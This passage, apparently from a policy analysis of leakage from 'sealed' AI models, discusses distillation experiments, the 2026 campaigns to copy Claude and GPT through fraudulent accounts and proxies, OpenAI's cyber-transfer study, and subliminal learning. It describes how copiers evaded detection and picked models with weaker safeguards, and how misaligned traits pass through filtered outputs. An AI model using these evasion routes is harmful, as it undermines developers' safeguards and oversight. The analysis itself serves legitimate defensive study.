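| Qwen3-4B, AppWorld | 7.3 | 35.1 | 48.2 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | 11.5 | 44.4 | 59.1 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, SWE-bench Verified | 2.7 | 18.0 | 27.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 5.8 | 27.8 | 35.2 | 88.2 |

These gains are much larger than those from trace inversion. The training data for AppWorld consisted of only 270 recordings of the teacher at work, totaling 4,218 steps. For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers made 4,000 recordings and kept the 2,970 in which the teacher succeeded. They trained each student only once on these recordings, so the resulting scores are less certain.

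Kopiczko and colleagues also trained the students on an open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, which completes 60.7% of the AppWorld tasks. Trained on its full reasoning traces, Qwen3-4B completed 29.2% and Qwen3-32B 27.8%. Both did better when trained on GPT-5.6 Luna's actions alone. The students therefore gained something from the closed model that they did not get from this open one. Trace inversion against GPT-5.4 mini mostly failed to give such evidence of transfer.

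Latent skill still played a part. Before training, Qwen3-4B could solve about 75% of the 2025 AIME problems but only 7% of the AppWorld tasks, so it could reason but didn't know how to complete a long task. With the open teacher, the researchers could compare the wording of the reasoning, and they found that students trained on actions, with or without summaries, mostly kept their own phrases, while students trained on full traces adopted the teacher's. This suggests that the actions taught the students what to do next without changing most of how they reasoned.

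The training and test tasks came from the same environment each time, so this is again narrow copying. The results don't show that learning to operate AppWorld's applications makes a student better at repairing software.

A sealed model that works as an agent for outside customers would give away more than one that only answers questions, because each action must leave the facility to take effect. Withholding the summaries would only partly help. When the researchers had another copy of the open teacher explain each action afterwards, without seeing the original reasoning, the explanations gave about two thirds of the benefit of real summaries. The operators could instead run the whole task inside the facility and release only the finished product, such as a repaired program. Customers would then have to hand over their software, and some would refuse.

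### Output size against weight size

A token takes up about four bytes as plain text, so a thousand traces of 5,000 tokens each, slightly more than s1 used, come to about 20 megabytes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up a terabyte, or 50,000 times as much. The table compares these amounts for a facility that releases a billion tokens, or four gigabytes, a day.

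| What leaves | Tokens | Size | Time at four gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 traces of 5,000 tokens | 5 million | 20 MB | 7 minutes |
| The traces for all 59,029 questions in the s1 pool | about 212 million | about 850 MB | 5 hours |
| 16 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens, the number in the 2026 campaigns against Claude | 16 billion | 64 GB | 16 days |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | none | 1 TB | 250 days |

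A cap on outgoing data works well against theft of the weights, because a thief needs nearly all of them. A cap of four gigabytes a day gives guards and inspectors most of a year to notice the theft, even if all the outgoing data is stolen weights. The cap also rules out pre-training a new model on the output, as the arithmetic for Llama 4 showed.

It probably makes broad copying harder too, though the evidence is older. Gudibande and colleagues used 150 million tokens, about 600 megabytes, and failed to transfer general ability to weak models. They guessed that success would take a data set closer in size to the one used for pre-training. Nobody has repeated their experiment with a strong 2026 open-weight model and billions of tokens, so it is hard to say where a useful limit would lie between 600 megabytes and the 64 gigabytes in the table.

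A cap on output volume does very little against narrow copying unless it is so tight that it also stops the approved work. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors who each ask a sealed model ten questions a day and get 500-token answers. The hospital receives 500,000 tokens a day, and in ten days it has as much text as a thousand long reasoning traces. These answers would teach a student model less than s1's carefully chosen set, because they would omit the reasoning and mostly concern routine cases, but a volume cap would treat both the same.

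A tighter cap would not have hurt s1 much either. Training on the best thousand examples instead of all 59,029 lowered its AIME score by one problem, and training on a random thousand instead of the best lowered it by four more. A facility would therefore gain more by restricting which questions a user may ask than how many. For instance, it could refuse sets of exam-style problems or require each medical question to refer to an actual patient. A copier with real patients could still send only the cases that its own model gets wrong, and a doctor who wanted help with difficult cases would send the same ones.

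## Large-scale copying through ordinary access: the 2026 campaigns against Claude and GPT

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and reported what the student learned. In 2026 American developers accused Chinese AI companies of doing the same thing secretly and on a much larger scale, collecting millions of answers, mostly through accounts opened under false names, and training competing models on them. Almost everything known about these campaigns comes from the developers and the US government, and the Chinese government disputes their account.

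### Three developers and 16 million exchanges

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, published the first detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese developers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, resellers that open accounts in bulk and pass on their customers' queries.

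| Developer | Exchanges | Share of the total | What it targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about a fifth | work as an agent, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | nearly four fifths | coding as an agent, use of software tools |

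Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek had the smallest share of the exchanges, but their number may understate what it gained. Some of its queries asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with marks for each. These marks can be used as scores in reinforcement learning, where the student model learns from its own attempts without having to imitate Claude's wording. Gudibande and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that a copier might get further with reinforcement learning than by imitation.

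### The accusations of September

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one, and checked the answers for signs of tampering by the provider.

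Anthropic published a second account the same month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It covers seven Chinese developers, including all three from February, and gives counts for five of them. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran for the whole period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Main use of Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
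| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million | reasoning data for fine-tuning its Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 | training data, partly from its own customers' questions |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | training data, partly from its own customers' questions |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | cleaning reasoning data, judging answers, writing tasks |
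| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 | new answers to its own customers' sessions, judging answers |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Better detection may explain part of the increase. An exchange is presumably one query and its reply. An agent can use dozens of exchanges in a single programming task, so the number of separate tasks must be much smaller.

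According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to build reinforcement learning environments and to research model design. That help would improve Alibaba's models even if Alibaba never trained them on Claude's answers.

Zhipu's campaign targeted abilities closest to the kind that might prompt a training halt. Anthropic says that Zhipu, before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, used public databases of software vulnerabilities to write hacking exercises. Zhipu first tried to get solutions from Fable, the strongest Claude model on general sale, but gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards made the answers less useful. It then took solutions from another American company's top model and had an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, grade them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these two models because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

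OpenAI followed with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on 30 September. It saw the first activity in early July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests of one suspicious type on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI then traced related prompts to more than 15,000 users. OpenAI said it had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July. Anthropic reports that some copiers recovered reasoning that Claude hides from its users, whereas OpenAI says the attempts on its models were not necessarily successful.

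The campaigns continued, and in November OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

### The denials and the evidence

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the agencies' advisory the next day as unfounded and without legal basis. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral method that AI companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of double standards because American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to an Associated Press story in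 Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

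In its reply, the ministry describes distillation as a normal method, and so do the accusers. They object to false identities, stolen payment cards and breaches of their terms of service. The two sides disagree about who was behind the accounts and what those people did with the answers.

Outsiders can check little of this, because only Anthropic can see its logs and it has published descriptions of them, not the records. It says it identified the three developers in February with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other companies. According to Anthropic, some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and others led to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

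OpenAI has disclosed less. It attributed a core group of the July accounts to people associated with Moonshot but gave no technical evidence and declined to say more "for security reasons", according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). It was not sure that all the accounts belonged to one actor. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI also did not say which models the accounts had targeted or how many of the users it had linked to Moonshot. Only the US agencies have claimed that the Chinese government probably knew.

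The accusers also have an interest in the matter because they compete with the accused companies, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts are not fully independent of each other, since both companies share their findings with government.

Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile with other evidence. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, which appears to be Zhipu's attempt on Fable. Most of the Moonshot traffic described in the report went to Opus. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

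The most likely explanation is still that Chinese companies copied American models on a large scale. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported such copying on their own services, and Toner told the Senate in April that the evidence was strong. The exact counts and the attribution of particular accounts are much less certain.

### An ordinary prompt, thousands of times

Anthropic published a prompt similar to ones it had seen repeatedly. In it, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst with "statistical rigor" and "deep domain knowledge", and to give insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Any bank or hospital might send a prompt like this, but Anthropic recognised the copying because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

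Inspecting one account at a time would often have missed the copying too. The 16 million exchanges in the February report average about 700 per account, which a programmer working with an AI agent could reach in a few days. OpenAI's July spike averaged four requests per user. Some copiers were less careful. Alibaba, for example, averaged more than 800 exchanges a day from each account at its peak.

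The accounts were identifiable by what they had in common. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans. The US agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than their price would suggest. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers.

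Copiers can hide the pattern of their queries by mixing them with other traffic. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and combined the copiers' queries with those of unrelated customers. After Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to the national security site Just Security. Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that the resellers earn money on each use, which gives them an incentive to bring in as much of this traffic as they can.

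A verifier checking a sealed model's log one query at a time would have passed the data-analyst prompt every time, provided data analysis was an approved purpose. To notice the copying, the verifier would have to compare queries across the whole log and across users. A sealed facility makes this easier in one respect, because all the queries are in one place, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each see only their own traffic and the copiers spread their queries over several services.

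But copying would also stand out less. Tens of thousands of nearly identical prompts are conspicuous on a public service with many kinds of customers, though they may be normal at a facility with a dozen approved users. A hospital that builds the sealed model into its software will send the same instructions with every patient's record, thousands of times a week, always about medicine. Anthropic's hallmarks of copying are heavy volume in a few areas, repetitive structure, and content valuable for training a model. The hospital would show the first two by using the model as agreed.

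The verifier would therefore have to rely on the content of the queries. Requests to score two answers, or a series of cases that match no real patient, would be reason to ask questions. Toner warned that many measures against copying are likely to flag legitimate customers too. At a sealed facility, a false alarm could cut a hospital off from a tool it depends on.

### Genuine conversations as training data

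Some of the companies in Anthropic's September report used conversations that real customers had with Claude instead of inventing questions. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. The customers had reached Claude through other companies' applications or routing services, which logged and sold the conversations. Anthropic says that proxy services often save conversations without their users' knowledge.

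According to the same report, Moonshot and DeepSeek collected such conversations from their own customers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude, showed the answers to people who thought they were using Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests went through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. DeepSeek did the same with some programmers who used its models through outside coding tools.

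According to Anthropic, the only source for these claims, Xiaomi took its customers' finished sessions with Xiaomi's models and replayed them to Claude to get better answers. Anthropic also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that MiniMax did so to collect the conversations.

The people who wrote the queries wanted the answers, so reading the queries would not have exposed any of these cases. Anthropic could still catch Moonshot and DeepSeek through the accounts that carried the traffic. The SenseTime case may have involved no suspicious accounts, because a conversation became training data only when somebody sold it.

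This is the harder problem for a sealed model, because the people who receive permitted outputs accumulate them. The hospital in the last section, with 100 doctors who each ask ten questions a day, would hold 365,000 exchanges after a year, more than twice the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. It would have good reasons to keep them as part of its medical records. Most of the cases would be routine, but a buyer could pick out the difficult ones. Somebody could also steal the records. Hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies, shortly before Toner testified.

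### What approved, named users would change

Nearly all the copying in Anthropic's February report depended on accounts under false names. A sealed facility that served only a short list of verified users would remove that route, along with the resellers. It would also make copying at that volume impossible to hide. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged a thousand tokens each, producing them would take the entire output of a facility that released a billion tokens a day for five months.

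Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. This is some evidence that restricting access works. But the copiers could easily use other strong models, and Zhipu's switch away from Fable suggests that they choose the models that are easiest to copy. If a state had sealed a model because no other model had its capabilities, copiers would have no substitute and more reason to try to copy it.

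The identity check has to apply to each user, because copiers can abuse approval by category. Anthropic found that they most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and a sealed facility would probably serve the same kinds of organisations. Proxy services also use access keys stolen from legitimate companies, so approving each user is not enough if anybody with a stolen key can send queries. The facility could accept queries only from machines it has installed itself.

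None of this stops an approved user from training a model on the answers or selling them. Naming users makes them easier to punish, because if copied material turned up in a model elsewhere, investigators would have a few organisations to question instead of thousands of fake customers. But this would deter copying only if someone could detect it and trace it to one user. The verifier could also inspect how recipients store and use the answers. Under an international agreement, that could mean giving a rival state's inspectors access to a hospital's records, which few governments would accept.

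### How much the copying contributed

Hardly anyone doubts that training on a stronger model's output helps, but people disagree about how much of the Chinese companies' progress it explains. The answer affects how worried one should be about leakage from a sealed model.

The US agencies make the strongest claim, that copying was the core of the Chinese companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement", and that it shortened development and cut costs. They also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. Their argument relies on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show how much the companies valued the answers, as does MiniMax's rush to a new Claude model within a day, but they don't measure how much the companies gained.

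The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They say DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on output from a dozen American models. Most of those came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 (GPT-5, for example, appeared that August), so they can't have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may mean the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek published during 2025.

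Anthropic makes the more moderate claim that the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. It adds that in its own research, distillation brought large gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Anthropic gives no figures, but its account fits Kopiczko and colleagues' finding that student models learned long tasks better from a closed OpenAI model than from an open one.

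The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the gains from distillation accumulate, because each generation of American models that Chinese developers distill leaves them with stronger models of their own. It adds that AI may soon speed up AI research, and cites MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If CNAS is right, even copying that providers soon stopped could have a lasting effect. The argument also applies to a sealed model, because closing the facility after a leak would not undo what outside models had already learned.

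Toner told the Senate that public information doesn't show how much distillation has boosted Chinese AI, but that it is unlikely to be the primary factor. She thinks several others matter at least as much, including the inventiveness of Chinese researchers and illegitimate ones such as the theft of trade secrets. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of taking confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. The September reports, published after Toner testified, describe a much larger volume of copying. They still don't show how much distillation has helped, because they count exchanges and don't measure what the student models learned.

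The s1 experiments further support the sceptics. DeepSeek's R1 was a better teacher of mathematics than Gemini or Claude 3.7, so by early 2025 Chinese developers had a good teacher for this kind of reasoning without any American model. The experiments also suggest that extra examples soon add little, so the hundreds of thousands of exchanges in one campaign may have been about as useful as the millions in another.

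Copying may have contributed little to skill in competition mathematics. It probably contributed more to skill in long tasks such as programming with software tools, where there was more to learn from American models. Anthropic says most of the copiers sought these skills.

Only the accused companies could measure directly how much the copied data helped, by training the same model with and without it. Outsiders may get an indirect test as American providers close off access. If Chinese development depends mainly on copying, Chinese models trained after that should fall further behind, although a shortage of chips would have the same effect.

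The main concern with a sealed model is whether the ability that led states to seal it gets out. Copying could account for a tenth of a company's overall progress and still supply most of its skill at breaking into computers. Zhipu seems to have wanted that skill in particular, and Fable's safeguards hindered it. But blocking dangerous subjects may not be enough. Anthropic says a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic has published no data for this, but OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports an experiment on how cyber skills transfer.

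## Harmless answers and dangerous skills: OpenAI's study of cyber capability transfer

The operators of a sealed model could approve only harmless queries, so that nobody gets its help with an attack. This rule keeps the dangerous skill inside the sealed model only if a student model trained on the harmless answers learns nothing useful for harmful tasks. Anthropic has claimed, without publishing data, that students do learn things useful for such tasks. OpenAI examined a closely related question in an internal study that it published on 20 November 2026.

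OpenAI's models help ordinary customers write code and defend their computer systems. OpenAI is concerned that a second model trained on many of these benign answers may learn skills that an attacker could also use. The second model would not inherit the safeguards that make the original refuse harmful requests.

### Two students of one teacher

OpenAI fine-tuned a pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive security. It trained one version on the teacher's exact reasoning traces and the other on the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool-use records that a customer sees. Every training run started from the same weights, so a difference in the two versions' scores should come from the difference in data.

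The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests after fine-tuning, and that the teacher was a model of Astra's class. OpenAI then put both students through a light round of reinforcement learning and tested them at several inference budgets, which limit how much computation a model may spend on a task. For a reasoning model, that mostly means how long it can think. At the largest budget the student with the exact traces still led, but at smaller budgets the other student overtook it. The Spanish news site OKDIARIO gives the same results in *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* and adds OpenAI's conclusion that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyber capabilities.

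The reversal may come from the length of the students' reasoning. A student that imitates long traces learns to reason at length, and a tight budget may cut it off before it reaches an answer. The other student worked out more of its own reasoning during reinforcement learning, where only the score counted, and its reasoning may be shorter. Comparing the length of the two students' reasoning would test this guess.

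The largest budget is arguably the one to worry about, because an attacker with a valuable target can afford a long run, and that favours OpenAI's reading. But the lead at that budget survived a light round of reinforcement learning, and a well-funded copier would do more. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by leading AI developers, notes that a student's ability depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier obtains and on the computation available for training. Nobody can yet say whether more reinforcement learning would widen the gap or close it. According to *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a conference paper, experiments conflict on whether distillation alone or reinforcement learning alone improves reasoning more.

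Several accounts of the study do not report the reversal. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, another Chinese report, covers only the result after fine-tuning. Asianet Newsable reported that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets", which is true but leaves out what happened at lower ones. The technologist O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, wrote that the students with exact traces won after both stages. Someone who read only these accounts would think that hiding the traces protects more than the study showed.

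### What the visible answers taught

A sealed model that releases answers but hides its reasoning can still leak attacking skill to a student model trained on those answers. The size of the leak is the difference between the student's scores on a test of that skill before and after the training. OpenAI instead set out to measure how much the exact reasoning traces add, and its baseline was a student already trained on the visible output. 新智元's account, the fullest in the press, includes no result for a student without distillation, and it doesn't name the tests or give any scores.

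Two sets of invented scores show why this matters.

| | Before distillation (*B*) | After visible output (*V*) | After exact traces (*E*) | Added by the traces (*E* − *V*) | Leaked by visible output (*V* − *B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little leaks in the open | 38 | 40 | 45 | 5 | 2 |
| Most leaks in the open | 10 | 40 | 45 | 5 | 30 |

Both sets fit the published finding that exact traces generally teach more. Hiding the traces prevents most of the loss in the first set but only a seventh of it in the second, where a facility that released only harmless answers with summaries would still give away most of the skill.

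Other experiments suggest that *V* − *B* could be almost anything. Zhang and colleagues' students mostly got worse after training on a closed model's answers and summaries, which is why a copier would want to rebuild the traces. Kopiczko and colleagues' students improved a great deal after training on a closed teacher's actions and summaries. The second experiment is closer to OpenAI's because the record of tool use consists largely of actions, so a substantial leak seems more likely than a small one. But Kopiczko and colleagues tested their students on the same kind of task they had trained on, while OpenAI is concerned with whether skill transfers from harmless tasks to harmful ones. Whether its study shows this depends on what its tests measured. Press accounts call them cybersecurity tests but don't explain how far they covered attack rather than defence.

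The operators of a sealed model could measure *V* − *B* before approving a use. They would fine-tune the strongest open-weight model on a sample of the proposed outputs, add reinforcement learning, and test its skill at cyberattacks before and after at several budgets. Training a second copy on an open model's answers would show how much of the gain was available without the sealed model. A halt agreement could then forbid any use that raised the score by more than an agreed margin.

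This test would have its own problems. The student might become dangerous, so it would have to stay in the facility too. The result would be out of date as soon as somebody released a stronger open-weight model. Operators who wanted to keep serving customers would have a reason to train the student badly, so the verifier would have to supervise the training.

### Who gains from the result

OpenAI designed the study, ran it and chose what to publish. It presented the results alongside its improved safeguards for hidden reasoning. The finding that reasoning traces teach more is a reason to hide them, which also makes OpenAI's products harder for competitors to copy. 新智元 reports that OpenAI declared support for three bills in the United States, including the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, and connects this to export controls on the chips its rivals need. Evidence that copying models spreads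 cyberattack skills strengthens the case for those controls.

O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for it and need it to supervise agents, since it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Operators of a sealed model would face the same trade-off if they hid its reasoning from approved users. They could partly make up for this by letting inspectors read the traces inside the facility.

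OpenAI reported the reversal at smaller budgets even though it weakens the company's argument, which is a reason to take the results seriously. A large *V* − *B* would be more awkward for OpenAI, because it would mean that the answers it sells teach attacking skill even when it hides the reasoning perfectly. But this doesn't show that OpenAI avoided the figure, since its stated question was what the traces add.

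Outsiders can't repeat the experiment with an Astra model because they don't have its traces. They could run the same comparison with an open-weight teacher, whose traces anyone can read, and also test the student without distillation. This would show whether the visible part of a teacher's defensive work is enough to teach a student to attack, though not how much an Astra model leaks.

### Why defensive work teaches attack

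There is good reason to expect some transfer in security, whatever its size. OpenAI had already written, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques". A defender who suspects a fault in a program reads the code to find where it mishandles its input, works out what an outsider could make it do, and usually demonstrates the fault to confirm that it is real before repairing it. An attacker needs the same steps except the repair. A student model that learns from the defender's complete work has therefore seen most of the attacker's work too, even though the material is labelled harmless.

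A defensive report is often worth having because it demonstrates the fault. Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* (2026) describes EVOHUNT, a research system that teaches AI agents to look for software faults. One agent audits a program, a second checks its findings against known answers, and a third revises a written playbook to correct the mistakes. Under one of the two resulting playbooks, the agent may not report a fault without a working exploit (code that uses the fault). A sample of that agent's findings contained no false alarms. A facility that wanted its sealed model to be this reliable would have to let it produce exploits, and customers might reasonably ask to see them.

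EVOHUNT also transferred skill without any training, by improving only the playbook and keeping the models' weights fixed. A playbook developed with a stronger model made weaker, cheaper models substantially better at the same job. An open-source model with one of these playbooks found real vulnerabilities in 11.3% of 371 test cases, compared with 9.2% for OpenAI's commercial Codex Security product. The test cases were vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, and the playbooks were developed from older ones, so the models were not just repeating answers.

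The longer playbook has about 2,200 lines. At 15 tokens a line, that is about 33,000 tokens, or three seconds' output from a facility that releases a billion tokens a day. A customer could ask a sealed model for a guide to auditing software, which is a defensive request, and give the guide to any other model. A check on output volume would miss this, and so would a search for distillation, because the customer would not be distilling the model.

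According to a personal blog post, monkfrom.earth's *Nobody Trained GPT-5.5 to Hack. It Beat Human Cyber Experts Anyway*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, believes that attacking skill is emerging as a by-product of better reasoning. If so, banning all security queries would not fully contain it, since a student could improve its reasoning on answers about ordinary programming. The data in OpenAI's study combined coding with defensive security, so the published results can't separate their effects. But reasoning alone isn't enough, since Kopiczko and colleagues' smaller student could reason well before training and still failed at most long tasks.

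Approving only harmless queries also keeps the model's safeguards from passing to a student. A model refuses when somebody asks for something forbidden. If the facility blocks such queries before they reach the model, it protects against direct misuse, but the outgoing answers contain no refusals. A student trained on them gets only examples of helpfulness and would have only the safeguards its own developer gave it.

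Some evidence suggests that the transfer is far from complete. *php2shell*, by the security firm Hacktron, describes a test in autumn 2026 in which closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a difficult exploitation task but open-weight models from Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek did not. The copying that American developers reported in 2026 had apparently not closed the gap. This was a single task, though, and the developers' safeguards may have kept the most useful answers from the copiers. The gap also means that a student model could learn more from a sealed model in this field than in competition mathematics, where open models are already strong teachers.

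### Whether to expect the same in biology

OpenAI names biology as a similar risk, since a model that assists research could also help someone develop a harmful pathogen. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, the company rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for biological and chemical capabilities, one step below its Critical rating for cybersecurity. The study was about cyber capabilities, so extending its findings to biology requires further argument.

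Much of that argument carries over. Medicine and the study of disease share methods and background knowledge with harmful work, and a student that learned to interpret experiments for one purpose could use that skill for another. Gudibande and colleagues found that narrow factual knowledge also transfers fairly well by imitation.

Exploits are much easier to score than biological work, however. A program can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a copier can run thousands of attempts and use the results as scores in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's second stage of training depends on scores of some kind. A real test in biology takes laboratory work and time, so a copier would have to rely on written questions with known answers or on another model's judgement. A student model might become good at answering such questions without being much help in the laboratory, where some of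 the skill lies in handling materials and is hard to put into text.

Subject filters may also work better in biology, where much of the danger comes from knowledge about particular organisms, which a reviewer can recognise and withhold. A method for finding faults, by contrast, applies to nearly all software. I therefore expect routine medical answers to teach less about causing harm than routine security work does, though general skill in planning and correcting experiments would be harder to filter.

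Weaker transfer would not make a biological leak less serious. Software owners can often fix a fault within days of learning about it, even if many are slow to, but there may be no comparable fix for a pathogen. An agreement would therefore need to permit a smaller gain for biology than for security, and operators would have to measure the biology gain with written tests, which are a poorer guide to real ability.

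## Traits passed through filtered data: the subliminal learning experiments

A subject filter works only if a reviewer can see everything a student model could learn from an answer. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an experiment in which this condition did not hold, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, an effect called subliminal learning. A sealed model's answers might therefore pass every content inspection and still change a model trained on them.

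### Number lists from a teacher that loves cats

The procedure is simple enough that several groups have repeated it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two students in the trace-inversion experiments. Their teacher was this model with an added instruction that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. They asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discarded every reply containing anything but such numbers and separators. They then trained a second copy of the model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. Finally, they asked this copy 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", a hundred times each and counted how often its replies named cats.

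With wolves as the teacher's favorite, the share rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% in the best run with Qwen's usual settings. With dolphins, training had no effect. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in Qwen only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

Training on any list of numbers might change a model's preferences, so the usual control is a student trained on lists from the same model without the instruction. These students don't acquire the preference. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its replies, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order. Transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply, so most of the signal lay in the sequences and little in how often each number appeared. This balance seems to vary between models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*,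 built artificial lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in the small Pythia models but only 5 to 36% in the larger OLMo models.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues also obtained the effect from a teacher that had learned its preference through fine-tuning rather than from an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also occurs when the teacher writes computer code or reasoning traces instead of numbers, again after filtering. The traits passed on include misaligned behaviour as well as preferences for particular animals.

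Cloud and colleagues found that the trait transferred only when teacher and student came from the same base model. When the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model, the preference for owls did not transfer.

### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, about a single small training step, that explains this condition. The version here measures imitation by squared error to keep the algebra short.

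Write *θ*₀ for the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and *f*(*x*, *θ*) for the scores that a model with weights *θ* gives on input *x*. The teacher learns something, and its weights move from *θ*₀ to *θ*₀ + *d*. If *d* is small, the teacher's scores on any input change by approximately

*f*(*x*, *θ*₀ + *d*) − *f*(*x*, *θ*₀) ≈ *J d*,

where *J* is the table of slopes that gives how much each score changes with each weight, measured at *θ*₀ on that input.

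The student starts at *θ*₀ and tries to match the teacher's scores on *x*. Its loss is ½‖*f*(*x*, *θ*) − *f*(*x*, *θ*₀ + *d*)‖². The gradient of this loss at *θ*₀ is *J*ᵀ times the difference between the student's scores and the teacher's, which is approximately −*J*ᵀ*J d*. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so with a learning rate *η* the student's step is

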